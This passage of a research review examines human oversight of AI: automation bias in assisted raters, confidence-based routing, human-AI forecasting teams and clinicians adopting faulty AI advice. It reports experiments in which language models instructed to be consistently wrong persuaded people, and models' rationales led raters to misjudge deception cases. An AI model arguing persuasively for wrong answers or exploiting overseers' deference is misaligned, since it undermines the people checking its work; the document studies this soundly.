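These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate Prolific study, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned raters at random, so the assisted raters may have differed from the unaided ones. Only 11 people did the robot tasks unaided. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the comparisons can't show whether candidate answers or subtasks did more harm. "The model was wrong" refers to the answer it gave when working alone, which sometimes differed from what raters saw. This mismatch was largest in factual research,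 where the models could search the web when working alone but not when assisting.

The answer key is another source of error, since the researchers accepted datasets with up to 10% of labels wrong. In one agent transcript, raters seemed to have deferred to a model's false alarm about stolen data, but the researchers read the transcript and found that the theft was real.

### Why assisted raters missed the right answer

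The right answer was often on the screen. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a listed candidate chose the right one on the deception questions, and 16% did on the questions about users' preferences. Both kinds of question have two possible answers, so tossing a coin would have been right about half the time. Raters could not see which candidate Sonnet preferred, which suggests that its rationale for the wrong answer was more persuasive.

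For example, in one of the insider-trading reports, the agent had disclosed the tip to its manager, and three unaided raters correctly judged the report honest. Sonnet's argument for deception was that the agent "attempts to obscure the true basis for the trade", and its argument for honesty was "partial disclosure". All three assisted raters chose deception, but reported less confidence than the unaided raters.

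The subtask method was meant to direct people's effort to the parts the model found hard. On the cultural questions, though, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters were reviewing a draft, like the pharmacist in the human-in-the-loop system.

A draft broken into many steps can also make a weak argument look thorough. In one question, a user worried about streaming's effect on writing had received two replies, and raters had to say which one the user preferred. Gemini filled in subtasks that all favoured the wrong reply, and all three raters who saw them picked it, after one to six minutes. Unaided raters got it right in 27 to 80 seconds. The correct answer is one user's preference, and raters did not see the earlier conversation, so this is weaker evidence of a mistake than the trading example.

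Shi and colleagues adapted both methods from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which had less alarming results. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. They gained 17.4 percentage points where the suggestions were right. Where the AI was wrong, they did not get worse, and their gain of 5.3 points was too small to distinguish from chance. Splitting questions into subtasks helped with factual research and reading comprehension, but not with detecting deception. The researchers thought this was because the subtasks focused on what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

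### Automatic routing

If help makes people copy the model, one alternative is to collect both answers independently and let a program choose between them. Shi and colleagues tried this with 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for choosing in each combination after seeing the test results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. In one of the pairings that improved, choosing between Sonnet and unaided people by how consistently each answered raised accuracy on the test questions from 67.0% to 67.9%, while perfect choices would have reached 79.1%.

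Routing fails mainly because a model's stated confidence doesn't reliably show when it is wrong. When one of Sonnet's right answers is paired at random with one of its wrong answers, its confidence is higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For Gemini the figure was 68%. Agreement among the human raters predicted correctness less well, at 64%.

The worst failures were on the safety questions. Three of the routing methods, one based on consistency and two on the content of the question, each missed about 59% of the available human corrections on robot safety, deception and suspicious agents, but only 3% to 4% on the other datasets. A system that sends people only the cases where the AI is unsure will never show them its confident mistakes. In 39 unsafe robot tasks, for example, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the consistency rule kept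 it even though people had the right answer.

Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure can still work if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where the task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences from AI responses were accurate. The AI checker was right on 87.7% of them and the majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

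Accuracy rose again, to 91.3%, when those raters could see the AI's search results and quoted evidence but not its verdict. Showing the verdict and confidence led raters to rely on the AI too much. As raters gained practice, evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help began to do harm.

### Wrong advice and confidence

Randomised experiments support the claim that advice itself reduces corrections. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The experiments used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the language model used almost always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer.

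When nothing depended on being right, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with access to it answered 9.2% correctly. The AI's advice was nearly always wrong, so these figures show roughly how often people reach the right answer when the AI doesn't. Access to the AI cut that rate by two-thirds. People with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some must have missed questions they would have got right without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, people's average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

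People also said "I don't know" far less often when they had access to AI. In the first experiment, they withheld an answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% with it. This matters for human oversight because an overseer who feels sure has no reason to pass the case to someone else.

Small financial stakes improved accuracy a little. When participants earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they asked for advice less often. In the three experiments with payments, accuracy with AI rose from between 7% and 11% to between 14% and 17%, still well below the 27% to 33% that people reached without AI for the same payments. Confidence with AI hardly changed, at 73.5. In the last experiment, participants saw the advice without asking for it, and the results were similar.

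Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions to make the AI fail, so their results show how people respond to bad advice, not how often they would receive it. Several newer models got most of the six questions right. The participants also had little besides their memory of the film to check the advice against. An overseer who can see the patient's record or the robot's plan has more information to check against.

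Seeing an AI's explanation may not be enough for people to catch its mistakes. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people classified the sentiment of texts or solved logic problems, some alone and some after seeing an AI's answer and explanation. On every item that the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. On average, people with AI advice still did better than either people or the AI alone, because they accepted enough of the AI's correct answers. However, they achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible from always choosing the better of the person's and the AI's answers.

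Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a test with law-school admission questions in which people who read a language model's explanations accepted 89.2% of its correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones. They scored 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 48.5% for people who saw only its predictions. Explanations worked better here than for judging deception, perhaps because readers can check an argument about a logic problem line by line.

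### Conversation and feedback

Most of these studies gave people advice they could not ask questions about. Conversation might make checking easier. Riedl and Weidmann found signs of this in ChatBench, the experiment with GPT-4o and Llama to which Kong and colleagues applied their model. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that with GPT-4o, people changed a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of questions and a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6%. With Llama, the figures were 25% and 12.3%. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

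That last result is weaker evidence of error-catching than it looks. A model that fails a question alone may get it right once a person rephrases it, in which case there was no mistake to catch. Estimates of the models' accuracy alone also vary. Riedl and Weidmann put GPT-4o's at 71%, so the human-AI pairs did better than the model, whereas Kong and colleagues used 88.4% and found that the pairs did worse. The experiment shows more convincingly that people differ in how well they work with an AI, and that those who perform best alone are not always the best collaborators.

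Discussing a question with an AI gives people much less protection from its mistakes if the AI argues for the wrong answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model instructed to be always right, right half the time or always wrong. Without feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right model 38%. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted the always-wrong model's position only 21% of the time and the always-right model's 67%.

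People can therefore learn to distrust a bad adviser within a few cases if somebody tells them when it was wrong. Overseers often don't get that feedback. If a pharmacist approves a harmful dose and the patient recovers anyway, nothing reveals the mistake. The models in this experiment also had a fixed instruction to mislead, and people might find it harder to learn to distrust an AI that was almost always right and misled them only when it had a reason to.

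### Crowdworkers and experts

Most of these participants were crowdworkers or students with little knowledge of the subject and little at stake, and trained specialists might catch far more errors. That is some reason to doubt that the absolute numbers, such as the 36.7% of Sonnet's errors that unaided committees got right, would hold for specialists. It is less reason to doubt the fall to 20.6% with help, because Shi and colleagues drew both groups from the same marketplace. Inexperience alone does not explain why people who could catch an error without help would miss it with help, although it might make them easier to sway.

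The type of participant made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 update, crowdworkers gained less from AI, compared with working alone, than other participants did. Studies of crowdworkers may therefore understate how much AI improves a professional's work. A larger gain wouldn't show that professionals catch more of the AI's mistakes, because it could also come from accepting more of its correct answers.

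Experts also seem to give good advice too little weight. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to discount even superior advice, while novices followed poor advice without enough scrutiny. Professional forecasters, for instance, gave an algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. The radiologists who gave too little weight to an AI's reading of chest X-rays made the same mistake.

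People who distrust machines in general still make useful corrections, but they also override more of the AI's correct answers. The better the AI, the fewer of these false overrides an expert can make before they outweigh the useful corrections. Trials with doctors test this more directly, because the doctors are checking the AI in their own field.

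## Do forecasting teams still gain from including people?

The best AI forecasters now do about as well as the best people. A forecasting team therefore gains from including people only if the people make different mistakes from the AI and the team combines the forecasts well. In the clearest success so far, a blend of an AI's forecasts and market prices was more accurate than either alone. In other tests, including people either didn't improve the forecasts or made them worse.

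Forecasting is an unusually good way to test hybrid systems because forecasts are scored against what happens, rather than against an expert's opinion or an answer key that may contain mistakes. People, models and combinations of the two can also answer the same question on the same day, and nobody can look up the answer to a question about next month.

Most studies use the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. For n questions it is

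B = [(p1 − o1)² + … + (pn − on)²]/n,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

Tests that use old questions are less reliable. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, gave 15 language models 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold after the outcomes were known. The large commercial models led the small ones by 35.8% at first, but by only 8.9% on questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. Much of the lead had apparently come from answers in the models' training data.

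Forecasting tests provide little evidence about manipulation resistance or goal stability, because organisers don't usually try to deceive the entrants, and the entrants are given the questions and a fixed goal.

### SAGE and the overconfident assistant

Early hybrids did better than people without machine help. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, 1,085 users forecast 398 questions over eight months. SAGE, the system described in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023), showed users machine-generated forecasts, then combined human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to more skilled forecasters and correcting for overconfidence. The combined forecasts were more accurate than a human-only baseline. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine forecasts also did better than those who saw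 only historical data. The main comparison was with people, so this is evidence of augmentation rather than complementarity.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested the same idea with language models. They asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions with one of three assistants. One assistant followed the methods of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They told the second to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar events happen. The third, used by the control group, was a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

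Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group. Without one question that had an outsized effect on the results, the good assistant improved accuracy by a little over 40% and the overconfident one by a little under 30%.

People can improve their forecasts by simply accepting overconfident advice, so improvement alone does not show that they filtered out the bad advice and resisted automation bias. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, a hesitant person forecasts 55% and the assistant forecasts 97%. The expected Brier score of a forecast p is (p − 0.8)² + 0.16, which gives 0.223 for the person and 0.189 for the assistant, where lower is better. Someone who copies the assistant therefore improves, and someone who settles halfway, at 76%, improves further, to 0.162.

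An average improvement cannot show which of these things people did. Automation bias lowers accuracy when the assistant is worse than the person, and a badly calibrated assistant can still be one that is rarely worse than an untrained forecaster. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, the advice was nearly always wrong, and people followed it and became less accurate.

### How well AI forecasts alone

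The comparison with superforecasters comes mainly from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news, generates sub-questions and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a result at least this favourable to the superforecasters would occur by chance 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms.

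Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were compared with a fixed set of old human forecasts. These came from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating. They normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and in randomised trials teams did better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself warned that extrapolating from 2024 gets less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

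Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid much of this problem. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records, answer the same live questions as the bots. They have three days for each question and can read and discuss each other's forecasts, which the bots never see. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

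100 × ln(bots' probability/professionals' probability).

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each average into how far the bots' probability for the actual outcome fell below the professionals', as a share of the professionals' probability. The summer 2026 result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

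| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) | 0.3% |

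The professionals' lead over the bots, which had been unlikely to be due to chance, shrank to almost nothing within about a year. Individual professionals still did well. In summer 2026, four of them beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal open forecasting contest, for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). By November, the blogger Scott Alexander thought AI equalled or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. His *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) lists conditional questions as a remaining challenge, for example how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A tournament can't easily score these because only one of the two election results happens.

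Some of the "human" forecasters in these contests may be human-AI hybrids. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the Metaculus professionals do the same, then hybrids have lost most of their lead over autonomous bots. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks the open question is how much human supervision the bots still need.

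People influence the bots too, as they did the chess engines. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran its own bots from one standard prompt, and the best of them came 18th out of 173, behind systems whose makers had added their own research tools and ways of combining forecasts. Seven of the ten best bot makers were hobbyists.

### The human forecasts inside market prices

Many AI forecasters also start from a number that people helped to produce. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the market's estimate from ten days before the deadline. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 on its index without this estimate, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. With the estimate they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by submitting it unchanged.

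Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The forecasts were significantly worse than the price in 442 sets, and none was significantly better after correction for multiple testing. This is a harsh standard because the due-date price was ten days more recent than the price given in the question. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. The superforecasters had also seen the earlier price, so both sides of the famous comparison were partly hybrids with a market.

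Agreement between an AI and a market can be misleading when the AI has seen the market's prices. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A minister who treated the model and the market as two independent sources would be committing correlation neglect.

Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI matched the market on US interest-rate decisions but did not beat it. The AI cited market trackers as a starting point in its explanations. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was briefly below 90%. The cut happened, but this is weak evidence that people forecast better than the AI or the market. Being certain instead of 92% sure lowers the Brier score on one question by less than 0.01, and Good Judgment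 has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services.

### What happens when people and AI are mixed

The best evidence for combining human and AI forecasts comes from the investment firm Bridgewater. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents research a question separately, a supervisor agent investigates their disagreements, and a statistical correction moves the final forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The researchers tested it on 322 prediction markets covering politics, economics and technology, with five forecast dates for each.

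The AI was less accurate than the market, with a Brier score of 0.126 compared with 0.111. A blend that gave about a third of the weight to the AI and the rest to the market scored 0.106, better than either alone. The 95% interval for the AI's weight was 0.12 to 0.47, which excludes zero, so the AI's forecasts probably contained some information that the market price lacked.

It may seem odd that adding a worse forecaster improves the result. Let A and M be the Brier scores of the AI and the market, w the AI's weight, and D the mean squared gap between their forecasts. Then the blend's score is

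wA + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D.

The first two terms are the weighted average of the two scores, here about 0.116. The blend scored about 0.010 better than this average because the two sources disagreed. D must have been about 0.044, so the AI and the market typically differed by around 20 percentage points.

The formula also gives a test for whether a less accurate partner is worth including. Adding the AI's forecast improves on the market alone if A − M is smaller than (1 − w)D. The same test applies to adding a person who is less accurate than an AI. Disagreement doesn't help if it is only random error. If a person copied the AI's forecast and added a random error, their Brier score would be worse than the AI's by exactly D, so they would fail the test at any positive weight.

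On 76 easier market questions from ForecastBench, blending the AI's forecasts with the market's did not help. The blend scored 0.079, better than the market's 0.097 but slightly worse than the AI's 0.075. This version of the AI seems to have seen the market price, because Alur and colleagues report 0.075 for their system with the price and 0.085 without it. If so, the AI's forecasts already reflected the judgment of people in the market before the blending.

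These blends involve the judgement of many traders, some of whom may be bots, so they provide little evidence about one person working with a model. A tournament on business ventures came closer to that case. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had people and models predict which of 30 technology projects, all still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, would raise more. The people were 346 managers and three investors with MBAs.

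The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that had a 0.74 correlation with the final ranking and put about 79% of pairs in the right order. People's rankings had correlations from 0.04 to 0.45, and the best person put about 60% of pairs in the right order. Neither crowds nor human-AI teams did better than the best model alone.

Such a large gap in skill makes a simple average unlikely to beat the model alone. Suppose a team averages the best model's ranking and the best person's with equal weights. If the correlation between their rankings is r, the average has a correlation of (0.74 + 0.45)/√(2 + 2r) with the outcome. This exceeds the model's 0.74 only if r is below about 0.29. The person and the model saw the same project descriptions, so their rankings were probably more correlated than that. Better weights could have improved on the model if r was below about 0.61, but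 a gain would have been hard to detect with only 30 projects. People who had met the founders might also have known something the model didn't.

### The Berkeley pilot

How people use the AI may matter as much as how good it is. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot in Berkeley, with 78 people in teams of three in the main study. Some teams had one of four language models and others had none. Each team answered 10 of 30 live questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each member entered their own forecast.

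Ming then grouped the people with AI by how they had used it. Some deferred to the model, some used it to confirm a guess, and some reasoned with it, questioning its answer and exploring what might make the forecast wrong. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25. They exclude one person with an impossible negative score.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Score |
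|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who deferred to the model | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used it to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned with it | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 |

The nine people who reasoned with the model did better on average than any of the four models alone, the best of which scored 4.6. Their average was slightly worse than the market's, though some individuals beat it, and Ming describes them as having matched or beaten the market. The nine who sought confirmation did worse than if they had answered 50% every time, so they must have made confident forecasts that were wrong.

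The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.5, only slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the models. Reporting only this average would have hidden that some of them did well and others did very badly.

The pilot is too small to show that reasoning with the model caused the better scores. Ming also formed the groups after the fact, and the people who reasoned with the AI differed from the rest in curiosity, intellectual humility and perspective-taking, and scored higher on reasoning tests. Some of the numbers are also hard to explain. The group that deferred to the AI scored 10.4, but people who copied the models should have scored close to 5.5, and even the weakest model scored 7.1. Scores among teams without AI varied remarkably little, given that the teams had answered different sets of ten questions.

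Ming also gave 30 other people a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Of these, 30% reasoned with it, compared with 21% in the main study. But the people who would probably have deferred to an ordinary model scored 14.9, about the same as people with no AI. Withholding the answer may encourage some people to think while depriving the rest of good advice.

### Why more of the same model adds little

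A team that wants different errors could also add more AI systems instead of people. This works poorly if the systems resemble each other. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, each with an error variance of 1, and any two have an error correlation of c. The error variance of their average is

c + (1 − c)/n.

If each model's errors have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with every other model's, averaging ten models reduces the variance only to 0.91, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it to 0.90. Adding a person to the ten models and giving them a third of the weight reduces the variance to about 0.80, if the person's errors have a variance of 1.2 and a covariance of 0.6 with each model's. The person improves the team more than any number of similar models could, despite being less accurate than each model.

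*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern among AI systems. The researchers tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team included xAI's Grok 4, which ranked only third in accuracy but whose forecasts were less like the others. Removing it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the rest of the team could make up for the loss of either one. The researchers used the same questions to choose the best team and to score it, so these figures are only a rough guide.

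Adding weaker members can also make a team's forecasts worse. Wilson reports that in summer 2026, a team of all 274 Metaculus bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the top ten's −0.26. The larger team had more variety, but also more bad forecasts.

This is an argument for including people whose errors differ from the AI's, but such people seem to be getting harder to find. The intervals in the Metaculus table are much narrower in spring 2026 than a year earlier, on about the same number of questions, which implies that the standard deviation of the score on a single question fell from over 40 points to under 20. The bots' forecasts had apparently moved closer to the professionals', which would make combining them less useful, although an easier set of questions could also have narrowed the intervals. Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of people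 and GPT-5 on ForecastBench, which also suggests that people with different errors are hard to find, even if that figure is inflated.

AI models can also be a source of different errors. Aitchison and colleagues got useful variety from Grok 4 and from a model they had fine-tuned for forecasting. A person who reads the AI's answer before giving their own may no longer differ from it in the way that made them useful. Some systems therefore collect judgements separately and use disagreement as a signal. In the hybrid confirmation tree, for example, a second person decides only if the first person and the AI disagree.

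AI can also do part of the supervising. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to read ten forecasts and write a final one, it scored 0.117, worse than the simple average at 0.114, because it gave too much weight to outlying opinions. An AI supervisor that searched for the facts the forecasts disagreed on, and changed the average only when it was confident, scored 0.1125. A human supervisor who just reads the rationales and goes with the most striking one might also give outlying opinions too much weight.

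### Which human forecasting failures survive

Averaging is best at removing inconsistency. People often give different answers to the same question on different days, and averaging tends to cancel out these random errors. Models are also inconsistent, and Alur and colleagues improved their Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114 just by averaging ten runs. Combining people and models also helps when one misses news that the other finds, or when one is too confident and the other too cautious, as in the example of the 80% event.

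Combining human and AI forecasts does not remove excessive caution if both have it. Alur and colleagues found that language models pull their forecasts towards 50%, giving perhaps 60% to an event that deserves 85%. They corrected this by multiplying the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by √3 (about 1.73), which turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%. Almost the same correction also improved the superforecasters' median forecasts, so averaging these with the AI's forecasts would have given results that were still too close to 50% and needed a separate correction.

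Mixing people and models also does little about people who look for support for what they already believe. The confirmers in Berkeley had access to models far more accurate than themselves, yet did worse than people who had no model. A program that combined their original guesses with the model's forecasts could have stopped them from discounting the model, but a person with the final say can always discount it.

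Errors in the shared starting point are even harder to remove. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted towards an end to the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. An AI that started from market prices would have moved with the market, and combining its forecast with the market's would have kept most of the error.

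## Do doctors correct clinical AI or adopt its errors?

Doctors do both, and in one recent experiment most participants did not notice that the AI advising them had stopped working. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in earlier tests, but edited its advice so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

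The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Afterwards, only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable.

The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, so 58% is also the rate of useful corrections there. Guessing would have given 50%.

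Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight: the hybrid does better than the AI alone, or it does no worse than the person alone. On the first ten recordings, the physicians missed the first standard, because the AI alone would have got 90% right. From the eleventh recording on, they met the first standard but missed the second. Half of them had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's advice, and these unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment. After the tenth recording, the final answers were less accurate than the unaided ones, so patients would have been better off with a doctor and no AI.

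On the last ten recordings, the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The researchers had expected answering first to protect people from bad advice. One possible reason for the result is that the question had only two answers. An AI that is always wrong then contradicts every correct first answer and agrees with every wrong one, so a physician who gives it any weight can only lose accuracy. The physicians who answered first also became less confident in their first answers, although those answers had not got worse, and this confidence fell before their trust in the AI did. They may have taken the disagreements as a sign of their own mistakes.

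The difference between the groups could also be chance, since a gap of 12.5 points with 24 people in each group has a standard error of about 7 points. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research that points the opposite way, in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The heart-sound result is good evidence that answering before seeing the AI's suggestion is not enough protection, but weak evidence that doing so causes harm.

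On the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken. Unaided answers, which relied on the same mismatched material, did not get significantly worse, which suggests the mismatch did not confuse people much. A bigger limitation is that real systems rarely fail so quickly or completely. A subtler failure would be harder to notice, although a doctor with the patient in the room would have more to check the AI against.

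### Other experiments with wrong advice

Three other experiments measured what clinicians do when an AI's advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025, in which all the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists made-up suggestions and told them that a new AI product had produced them. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ohio State University engineers Morey, Rayo and Woods report their results from testing a patient-monitoring tool on nursing students and nurses.

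| Participants | Task | How often the AI was wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 doctors in Pakistan | Diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT | Three of six cases for half the doctors, none for the rest | Diagnostic reasoning score of 73.3% with flawed advice and 84.9% with sound advice |
| 27 radiologists | Rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer | None of the first 10, then 12 of 40 | Correct ratings fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46% when the advice was wrong |
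| 450 nursing students and 12 nurses | Rate their concern for ten intensive-care patients | Varied from case to case | 53–67% better than without AI when predictions were most correct, 96–120% worse when they were most misleading |

The doctors in Pakistan resisted much of the bad advice. One group received flawed advice in half of its cases and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of all its cases, compared with 90.5% for the group given sound advice. If the flawed advice lowered accuracy only in the cases that contained it, the doctors got about 62% of those cases right. They could ignore ChatGPT and look things up elsewhere, whereas the physicians in the heart-sound study had only the recording. All the doctors in the trial had taken the course and had access to AI, so the trial cannot show how much the course helped or whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

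The radiologists followed wrong suggestions much more often. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The ten correct suggestions at the start had given them a reason to trust the product. They were also using a scale with several categories, so a suggestion one step away from their own rating may have seemed reasonable.

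The nursing percentages are changes in how well participants told emergencies from other cases. Participants rated their concern from 0 to 10, and did well if they rated emergencies higher. If nurses without AI rated emergencies 3 points higher than other patients on average, a 67% improvement would widen the gap to 5 points, and a 100% decline would eliminate it. A 120% decline would leave nurses slightly more concerned about the patients who were not in danger.

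Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that when nurses saw a misleading AI prediction, they got cases wrong that they found easy alone. The nurses and the AI made few of the same errors, so the nurses should have been well placed to correct it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and some participants also saw annotations of the relevant vital signs. Performance collapsed even when these annotations did not support the prediction.

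A hospital could overlook this problem if it judged the tool by its average effect. A gain of 53–67% and a loss of 96–120% cancel out only when between 31% and 41% of predictions are of the most misleading kind, so a tool with one such prediction in twenty would still show a clear benefit on average.

### Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) became the standard example of doctors failing to benefit from a better machine. In this trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone outscored both groups by about 16 points. These figures for the 2024 trial come from *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues,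 2026), which reports a similar trial with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.

Their 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases and could list up to three possible diagnoses for each. The list included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with GPT-5's suggestions, while GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. The suggestions helped the clinicians a great deal, but the clinicians must have rejected about a quarter of GPT-5's correct answers, or more if they corrected any of its mistakes.

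Bentegeac and colleagues recorded clinicians' answers before and after they saw GPT-5's suggestion. When a clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the clinician switched to a correct answer in 85 of 178 cases. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This probably overstates the clinicians' resistance to incorrect suggestions, because the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right.

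People who expected AI help got 25.4% of their first answers right before receiving it, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI, perhaps because they put less effort into answers they knew they could revise. The AI group's rise from 25.4% to 57.5% therefore overstates the benefit, and comparing the two groups is fairer.

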